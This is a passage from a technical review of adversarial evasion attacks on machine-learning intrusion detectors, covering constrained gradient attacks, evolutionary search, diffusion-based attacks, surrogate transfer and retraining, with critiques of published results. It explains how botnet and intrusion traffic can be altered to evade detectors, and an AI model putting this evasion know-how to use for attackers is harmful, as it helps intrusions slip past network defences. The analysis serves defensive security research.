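Part of this difference probably comes from CPGD's step sizes. With the reported settings, its first step is a tenth of the budget, and each later step is a tenth of the one before. If the gradient has a length of one, ten steps can move the record by at most a ninth of the budget. CAPGD's first step can move it by the whole budget. As in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment, the weaker attack may have been unable to move the record far enough.

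Removing one component of CAPGD at a time supports this explanation. On the phishing TabTransformer, detection was 34.6% without adaptive steps, 12.6% without the random start, 11.8% without the original start and 10.9% without repair after each step. Repair made no difference on this model and clearly helped only on the credit data.

### Botnet traffic

The botnet dataset is the only one of the four that contains network traffic. It's a version of CTU-13 whose rows summarise packets, bytes and durations for a list of common ports, so a row doesn't describe a single connection. It has 756 features and 360 linear constraints, and the attacker can change 432 of the features. Roughly 400 of the approximately 55,000 test rows (0.74%) are botnet traffic.

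The table gives the percentage of botnet records detected. MOEVA is an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients.

| Model | Unaltered | After CPGD or CAPGD | After MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TabNet** | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| **VIME** | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| **RLN** | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| **TabTransformer** | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| **STG** | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Neither gradient attack produced a valid evasion on any of the five detectors, but MOEVA reduced VIME's detection rate by more than half and TabNet's to zero. Testing with only the two gradient attacks would have made all five detectors appear fully robust.

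MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects the best for the next generation. Its three objectives are to minimize the score for the correct class, the change from the original and the total penalty. Here it ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, so it could try 10,000 versions of a record.

Even MOEVA's results overstated robustness. RLN's detection rate was initially 94.0%, but it fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of generations, and to zero at 1,000 generations. VIME's also fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG withstood the longer search, but when the budget rose tenfold to 5.0, TabTransformer's detection rate fell to 86.5%. STG still detected 95.3%, though proving it robust would require a bound that covers every permitted record, not just those the searches tried.

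The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. On the phishing TabTransformer, CAA took 17 seconds and reduced the detection rate to 8.9%, compared with 75 seconds and 18.2% for MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeded, so running it first only added time.

### Why the gradient attacks failed

The published figures rule out some explanations for CAPGD's failure on the botnet data. More iterations didn't improve CAA, although on RLN, VIME and TabNet this could hide an improvement in CAPGD, because MOEVA would have found the same evasions anyway. The evidence is clearer for TabTransformer and STG, where any CAPGD success would have lowered the model's accuracy under CAA. A larger budget also made little difference for most models.

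Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid record as correctly classified, so their scores don't show why CAPGD failed. It may have fooled the detectors often but broken a rule every time, or it may never have crossed the decision boundary. Counting how many altered records fooled the detectors before the validity check would distinguish the two, and listing the broken rules would show which constraints CAPGD had trouble satisfying.

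The repair probably didn't help much, because it only handles exact formulas and most of the constraints described are limits. For example, the attacker can't reduce the number of connections, and packets can't exceed 1,500 bytes. The penalties therefore had to enforce these limits, and the attack adds up all the penalties without weighting them.

A penalty for constraint violations may not keep the attack within the limits. If raising a feature past its limit increases the loss by 2 per unit and the penalty by 1, the attack still gains by breaking the rule. If the loss rises by only 0.5 per unit, the penalty outweighs it, but a fixed-size step can still land slightly past the limit, and one slight violation among 360 rules makes the whole record invalid. When several penalties are active at once, their gradients can also outweigh the detector's.

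Whole-number features may also cause trouble, because many of the columns are counts and a gradient step usually produces fractions. Rounding them can undo the evasion or break a rule that the unrounded record obeyed. An evolutionary search can try whole-number changes directly and doesn't need a smooth path between them. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has tested them separately on this dataset.

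PGD examples can be useful for training even when the attack finds no valid evasions. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained VIME on PGD examples, its detection rate under CAA rose from 40.8% to 94.0%. But the 94.0% was measured with the shorter search, and RLN also scored 94.0% before longer searches reduced its score to zero. After the same kind of retraining, TabNet detected only 0.2% of unaltered botnet records.

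### Do constraints protect detectors?

Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues expected the rules of network traffic to make detectors harder to fool than image classifiers. They tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), a revision of their 2020 study.

The rules came from the training data. The attack could use any combination of protocol and feature that appeared in at least one record. On NSL-KDD, this left 112 columns available for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP. The method can exclude legitimate combinations that are absent from the data, and it doesn't check relations between numeric values.

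Their attack is a version of JSMA that can raise or lower each feature it chooses and then corrects any protocol mismatch this creates. If it switches a UDP flow's service to FTP, for example, it also changes the protocol to TCP and sets any columns that TCP can't use to zero.

The constraints offered almost no protection. White-box attacks succeeded on 99% to 100% of attempted inputs for five NSL-KDD detectors and on 100% for five UNSW-NB15 detectors, compared with 94% to 100% on two image datasets without constraints. For one NSL-KDD detector, the attack changed about four features per record on average. Its success rate against that detector was low in only one category, user-to-root attacks, at 4%. Records in this category are too rare in the dataset to affect the overall rate much.

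The NSL-KDD experiment and the botnet benchmark use very different attacks and rules, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. JSMA can replace a whole category in one move and then repair it, whereas PGD makes small changes to many columns at once. The botnet data also has hundreds of numerical limits that the NSL-KDD experiment didn't impose. Both studies show that valid evasions can exist even when PGD doesn't find them.

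A valid combination of column values may also describe a different intrusion. One common change was to set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, but an attack on a web server can't become traffic to a chat server and still reach its target. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to verify that an altered attack still works, particularly for a dataset as old as NSL-KDD.

They therefore tested how many features the attack needs to be able to change. They froze random sets of features and tried to disguise 317 records that the detector classified with high confidence, using 55,723 different sets. The success rate began to fall when the attack could change only about 12 of the 41 features, and was slightly below 50% with five. This is good evidence that the weakness doesn't depend on a handful of features. But a real attacker's success rate could differ, because the features they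 can change aren't a random selection. For example, five timing features might be much less useful than a set that includes the service.

### Foundation models and CaFA

CaFA runs a version of PGD designed for tabular data, then projects the result onto rules extracted from the data by software. These rules specify combinations that can't occur, such as a UDP record with TCP flags. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) report that CaFA finds more feasible evasions than earlier methods, with fewer and smaller changes. They chose CAPGD and CAA for their own tests because CaFA's rule extraction can't handle very large numbers of constraints. That could be a problem for data like the botnet benchmark.

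A tabular foundation model is a network trained on many synthetic tables that classifies new rows using labelled examples supplied alongside them. Djilani and colleagues found such models vulnerable to CAA on other kinds of data, but left out the botnet dataset because its 756 features exceed the models' limit of 500. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested such models on traffic data from CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet infections in connected devices.

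Their PGD attack resembles CAPGD, with momentum and shrinking steps, but it has no repair step or traffic rules and can change every feature. They computed it on a surrogate network and compared it with random noise under the same max-norm limit. On CIC-IDS2017, PGD changed the predictions of TabPFN-2.5, a foundation model, on up to 38 percentage points more rows than noise did. For TabICL, another foundation model, the difference was 35 points at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but less than one point at 0.50.

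Without the noise comparison, a high success rate could be mistaken for evidence that the gradient had found a special weakness. The comparison somewhat favours PGD, though. Nassiri and colleagues drew each noise value uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the noise changed features by half the limit on average, while PGD tends to move them all the way to it. Noise that adds or subtracts the full $\varepsilon$ at random would be a fairer control. Because the attack ignored traffic constraints, the results provide little evidence about whether those constraints protect these models.

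### NetDiffuser

Kumar and colleagues try to keep altered records realistic by training a diffusion model instead of writing explicit rules. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from data step by step. Their attack, NetDiffuser, adds noise to a real record, then removes it gradually, making small adversarial changes along the way. Each denoising step pulls the record back towards patterns in real traffic. The attack changes only features weakly correlated with the others: 16 on UNSW-NB15, 30 on CIC-IDS2017 and 27 on CIC-DDoS2019.

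The NetDiffuser paper compares its attack with plain PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, with 40 steps of 0.01. The table gives accuracy in percent for a detector with one hidden layer, and its NetDiffuser results are for the version that makes its changes with PGD. The filter is MANDA, a separate detector that tries to remove adversarial examples before classification.

| | Unaltered | PGD | NetDiffuser | PGD, filtered | NetDiffuser, filtered |
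|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UNSW-NB15** | 89.1 | 16.4 | 67.5 | 63.7 | 48.3 |
| **CIC-IDS2017** | 95.3 | 5.6 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| **CIC-DDoS2019** | 99.8 | 1.3 | 70.5 | 84.2 | 79.8 |

PGD does far more damage without the filter. NetDiffuser has an advantage only with the filter, and on CIC-IDS2017 the difference is negligible. The abstract's claim of a success rate up to 29.93% higher refers to results after filtering.

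On UNSW-NB15, the filter lowered accuracy under NetDiffuser from 67.5% to 48.3%. The filter therefore caused part of the attack's apparent success there, and an operator facing this traffic would get higher accuracy by switching it off.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of NetDiffuser's denoising from the effect of altering fewer features than PGD. Running PGD on the same 16, 30 or 27 features would separate them. Weak correlation between features doesn't guarantee a valid record either. Kumar and colleagues treat the minimum forward packet length as fairly independent, but raising it above the recorded mean produces an impossible flow.

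## Transfer tests and experiments with real traffic

An attacker outside the network can't compute a detector's gradient, so white-box results apply to that attacker only if examples made on one model also fool another. In a transfer test, researchers train a surrogate model on data an attacker might have, use its gradients to alter records with FGSM or PGD, and then test the real detector on those records.

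Two linear detectors show how much of the attack can get lost on the way. Let the surrogate's weights be $v$ and the target's $w$. FGSM on the surrogate lowers the target's logit by $\varepsilon\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)$, whereas the target's own gradient would lower it by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. The share of the effect that transfers is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

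This is 1 if the weights have the same signs and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. The three-feature detector from earler had weights of $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and its retrained version had $(1, 1, 1)$. The signs differ on one feature, so only a third of the effect transfers. The old detector's example lowers the new logit by 0.2 instead of 0.6, which is why the new detector caught it. The surrogate has to match the target in which direction to push the influential features, but it doesn't otherwise have to be a close copy.

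### What the surrogate has to share

Adversarial examples can transfer between detectors trained on different records. In the doctoral thesis *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, Debicha (2023) split most of NSL-KDD's training file into two halves. He trained a neural network on one half and five other detectors on the other: a support vector machine, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, a decision tree and a random forest. FGSM and PGD examples made on the neural network lowered the accuracy of all five, though by less than the network's own. A majority vote of the five was also vulnerable.

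But both halves came from the same simulated network, with the same attack tools, so an attacker who collects traffic elsewhere would get a much worse match.

These tests also assume that the surrogate and target use the same features, which is a big assumption. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that an attack is no longer black-box if the attacker knows the target's features and how it extracts them. By that standard, most transfer tests are grey-box. This seems right, because choosing and scaling the features is a large part of building a detector, and an attack built on a surrogate with different features may change ones that the target doesn't use.

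### Whether iterative attacks transfer worse

PGD follows the surrogate's loss closely, including irregularities that come from that model's training and that another detector may not have. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original record, which different models are more likely to share. PGD could therefore succeed more often than FGSM against the surrogate but less often against the target.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi ran both attacks on a feed-forward surrogate for CIC-IDS2017, with 78 features scaled to between 0 and 1. They moved altered values back into valid ranges, checked the TCP flags, and tested the examples on four separately trained detectors. The table gives accuracy in percent on 20,000 flows.

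| Target | Unaltered | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feed-forward** | 98.2 | 80.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 35.0 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| **Convolutional** | 94.1 | 78.5 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| **Logistic regression** | 96.1 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 61.5 | 70.0 |
| **Random forest** | 99.9 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 |

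PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the feed-forward target, which has the same type of architecture as the surrogate. It did less damage than FGSM to the convolutional network at every budget, and to logistic regression at the two larger budgets. At first sight, these results match what the theory predicts.

About four fifths of CIC-IDS2017 is benign, so a detector that labels everything benign is about 80% accurate. The convolutional network scored about 80% under PGD at all three budgets, and may have been missing nearly every intrusion. Its 62.5% under FGSM must include many false alarms, since missed intrusions alone can't push accuracy much below 80%. PGD may therefore have hidden more intrusions than FGSM while causing fewer errors overall. Separate counts of missed intrusions and false alarms would show whether it did.

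Tests on nine NSL-KDD detectors also gave mixed evidence. PGD examples made on a logistic regression transferred better than those made on a neural network to every target except the random forest, which fits the idea that a simpler surrogate has fewer quirks for the attack to exploit. At one budget, the logistic regression's examples fooled four of the targets every time. But longer runs didn't seem to hurt transfer. Examples from 10,000 iterations on the neural surrogate generally transferred better than those from a 2,000-iteration variant, even though the variant checked its progress against the target.

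### Detectors made of trees

FGSM and PGD need gradients, which decision trees don't provide, but an adversarial example generated on a neural network can still move a feature across one of a tree's thresholds.

In Debicha's test, the decision tree and random forest lost the least accuracy. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi also describe their forest as consistently robust, but it scored exactly 80.49% in all six tests, and the simplest explanation is that it labelled every altered flow benign. The reported attack success rate supports this. Slightly more flows went from right to wrong than the fall in accuracy accounts for, so a few must have gone from wrong to right. This would happen if the forest stopped raising alarms, because flows it had wrongly flagged would then be correctly labelled benign.

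If so, the most "stable" model in the study detected no attacks, even at the smallest budget. Raj and colleagues' forest probably failed in the same way.

Outliers may explain why the score didn't change with the budget. Under min-max scaling, they can make even a step of 0.01 large enough to move a feature past every relevant threshold, so a larger step has no further effect.

In the nine-detector experiment, ZOO, which queries the detector to estimate gradients, failed against the decision tree and the forest because their outputs are flat. HopSkipJump and a similar method also query the detector, but they need only its final label and search along the boundary between labels. They succeeded on more than 86% of attempts against both models.

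Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi set tighter limits on the query attacks, with ε = 0.03 and ten iterations on 1,000 flows. HopSkipJump lowered their forest's accuracy by 18 points and ZOO by about 5. Both attacks need the detector's outputs, which an outsider normally can't see.

### A second dataset

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi then tested the same four models, without retraining them, on one day of traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They applied FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.03, again using the surrogate trained on the 2017 data.

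| Target | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random forest** | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| **Feed-forward** | 67.4% | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| **Logistic regression** | 8.0% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| **Convolutional** | 3.6% | 18.5% | 34.7% |

They conclude that adversarial examples don't automatically transfer to a different dataset. However, 72.6% of this traffic is benign, so the forest may have been labelling almost everything benign before the attack began. If so, it was already missing most of the malicious traffic, and the attack could do little to reduce detection further.

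Logistic regression and the convolutional network misclassified more than 90% of flows, and the attacks made them more accurate. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi compare the perturbations to harmless data augmentation. A simpler explanation is that when most of a detector's answers are wrong, an attack that reverses its answers will correct many of them. Such low scores could also mean that the labels or scaling didn't match between datasets.

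The feed-forward network is the only useful test here. It lost less than four points, but it was also doing worse than a detector that never raises an alarm. The experiment is good evidence that these models fail on a new network, but it provides little evidence about whether the attacks would transfer to a detector that works there.

### Botnet traffic within an attacker's control

*Adv-Bot* (2023) describes an attack designed around what a botnet operator controls, which includes traffic in both directions. Debicha's thesis includes the full experiments.

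The attack edits only a flow's duration, its packet count and the bytes sent each way. It recalculates dependent features, such as bytes per second, and leaves addresses and connection states unchanged. It shifts the editable values towards those of benign traffic, without using a gradient, until a surrogate labels the flow benign.

Debicha trained the attacker's and defender's models on separate halves of botnet data from CTU-13 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each side had a feed-forward network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbours classifier. The defender's models detected roughly 96% or more of the unaltered botnet flows. The table shows the share of flows these models detected after the attack, averaged over the three models.

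| Botnet | Feed-forward surrogate | Random forest surrogate | Nearest-neighbours surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neris** | 15% | 28% | 26% |
| **Rbot** | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| **Virut** | 32% | 47% | 34% |
| **Zeus and Ares** | 0% | 33% | 34% |

The feed-forward surrogate gave the attacker the best results on all four rows. The defender's forest still caught 69% to 90% of the altered Virut flows, depending on the surrogate, while nearest neighbours caught at most 24%, a large difference that the averages do not show. The models' settings mattered much less. On Zeus and Ares, average detection was 22.3% when the defender used the attacker's settings and 22.4% when it used different ones.

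These results look very different from those of Simonetto and colleagues, whose constrained gradient attacks found no valid evasions on botnet data also derived from CTU-13, but the two tasks have little in common. Simonetto's rows combine many connections, while Debicha's describe single flows with far fewer features. Simonetto's attack also had a fixed budget, whereas Debicha's could keep increasing the change until it evaded the surrogate.

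It is less certain that the altered botnet traffic would still work. Debicha argues that it would, because the attack changes only quantities the operator controls and keeps related features consistent. But he tested flow records and doesn't report sending the altered packets or running a botnet with them. The largest change to a packet count in his Zeus and Ares results is 0.498 packets, and real flows contain only whole packets. Rounding might do little harm because most of the changes are small, averaging under a tenth of a second and under 200 bytes in each direction, but someone would still have to test the rounded records.

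Debicha also built a filter that detected 93.4% of the altered flows. One of its three parts uses only features that the attack can't change, yet it scored around 70%. This is possible because every altered flow began as botnet traffic, while the "clean" class also included benign traffic. Some of the filter's accuracy may therefore come from recognising botnets rather than alterations. The attacker also didn't adapt to the filter.

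Other researchers work with packets instead of flow records, as Espindola and colleagues did in their validity check and You and colleagues in their reinforcement-learning attack. *DeepRed* (2025) criticises earlier studies for altering flows when the malicious activity happens in packets, and for assuming unrealistic attackers. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT* claims its packet-level attack evades several deep-learning detectors while obeying the constraints of industrial networks.

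### What a real attacker can know

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed work published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the conditions needed to reach it. One branch covers changes to the feature vector. An attacker on this branch needs access to the numbers inside the detection system, knowledge of which features to change, and current knowledge of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this highly impractical for an outsider.

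The other branch covers changes to packets, which an attacker can at least access. The attacker has to keep the packets valid and the intrusion working while producing features that fool the model, and changing one feature may change others in unhelpful directions. The attacker therefore still needs most of the knowledge required by the first branch.

The tree lists obstacles but doesn't measure how often attackers overcome them. It may be weakest on commercial detectors, where elShehaby and Matrawy argue that differences between installations would keep an attacker from learning much about a purchased product. A copy could still reveal the features and scaling, and an attacker who owned one could query it freely.

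They identify three routes with some practical promise:

- **Blind changes.** In a 2024 study, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi added random padding to packets without using any knowledge of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy rate this as the most practical route, but warn that the changes may have no effect or make the traffic easier to detect.
- **Side channels.** Ennaji and colleagues inferred a detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor load. These signs also vary with ordinary network conditions, and collecting them takes long enough that an administrator might notice.
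- **A surrogate trained on current data.** *Adv-Bot* is their example. They object that it gives the attacker half of the target's training data. According to Debicha's thesis, the two sides actually had separate halves of the same dataset. The objection still has some force, because a real attacker would rarely have labelled data that matches the defender's so closely.

elShehaby and Matrawy also question the assumption that an attacker might control the detection system well enough to query it. Someone with that much access could try changes one by one and wouldn't need a gradient.

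### When the gradient is out of date

Operators may retrain their detectors regularly because networks change. An attacker who calculates a gradient before the detector is retrained and uses it afterwards is making a transfer attack from the old model to the new one.

elShehaby and Matrawy tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three detectors that they retrained daily on a mixture of old and new traffic. The training data contained no adversarial examples. They ran FGSM, BIM and PGD on the whole test set using gradients from the same day, the day before and two days before. These are the PGD results:

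| Detector | Measure | No attack | Same-day gradient | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feed-forward** | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| | Recall | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| **Convolutional** | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | Recall | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| **Linear support vector machine** | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
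| | Recall | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining weakened the attack. The feed-forward detector missed half the attacks when they were crafted with a same-day gradient, but only about one in ten a day later. It did slightly worse on the second day, so the protection doesn't necessarily grow as the gradient gets older.

The convolutional network's low accuracy under the same-day attack came mainly from false alarms. It missed only 8% of the attacks, but its precision was 55.1%, which implies that it flagged about three quarters of the benign flows. Retraining this detector mostly reduced false alarms rather than evasion.

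After one retraining, the support vector machine's scores under all three attacks were identical to those before the attack, which is suspicious. By the formula for linear detectors, the old gradient would have almost no effect only if the new weights had little relation to the old ones, and that would be surprising after one day of retraining on data that includes earlier traffic. A fault in the test, such as using unaltered records, could also produce these scores.

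It is hard to credit the new data for the other recoveries because no test compared two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Such networks also have different gradients, so an attack computed on one may lose some of its effect on the other. This comparison would show how much of the protection comes from daily updates.

elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that constant retraining could make a calculated perturbation comparable to random noise. They didn't test random noise, and the feed-forward detector still missed 10% to 14% of attacks under PGD with old gradients, compared with none before the attack. They also acknowledge that an update can make a detector vulnerable to an example that it previously resisted. Retraining looks like a useful side benefit of keeping a detector current, but not a reason to stop testing it.

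### Evidence from deployment

In all the transfer and retraining experiments, the researchers used public datasets and attacked detectors they had trained themselves, none of which was protecting a live network.

The closest evidence about real attackers comes from "Real attackers don't compute gradients", a position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the paper came from a collaboration between academia and industry, whose members couldn't identify an attacker who used gradients to craft a real attack and argue that attackers prefer simpler methods that also work.

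That paper covers machine-learning security in general, not intrusion detection specifically. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for a more visible attack. A successful evasion raises no alarm, and an investigator who later discovers the intrusion may be unable to tell whether the attacker calculated the extra bytes or added them at random.
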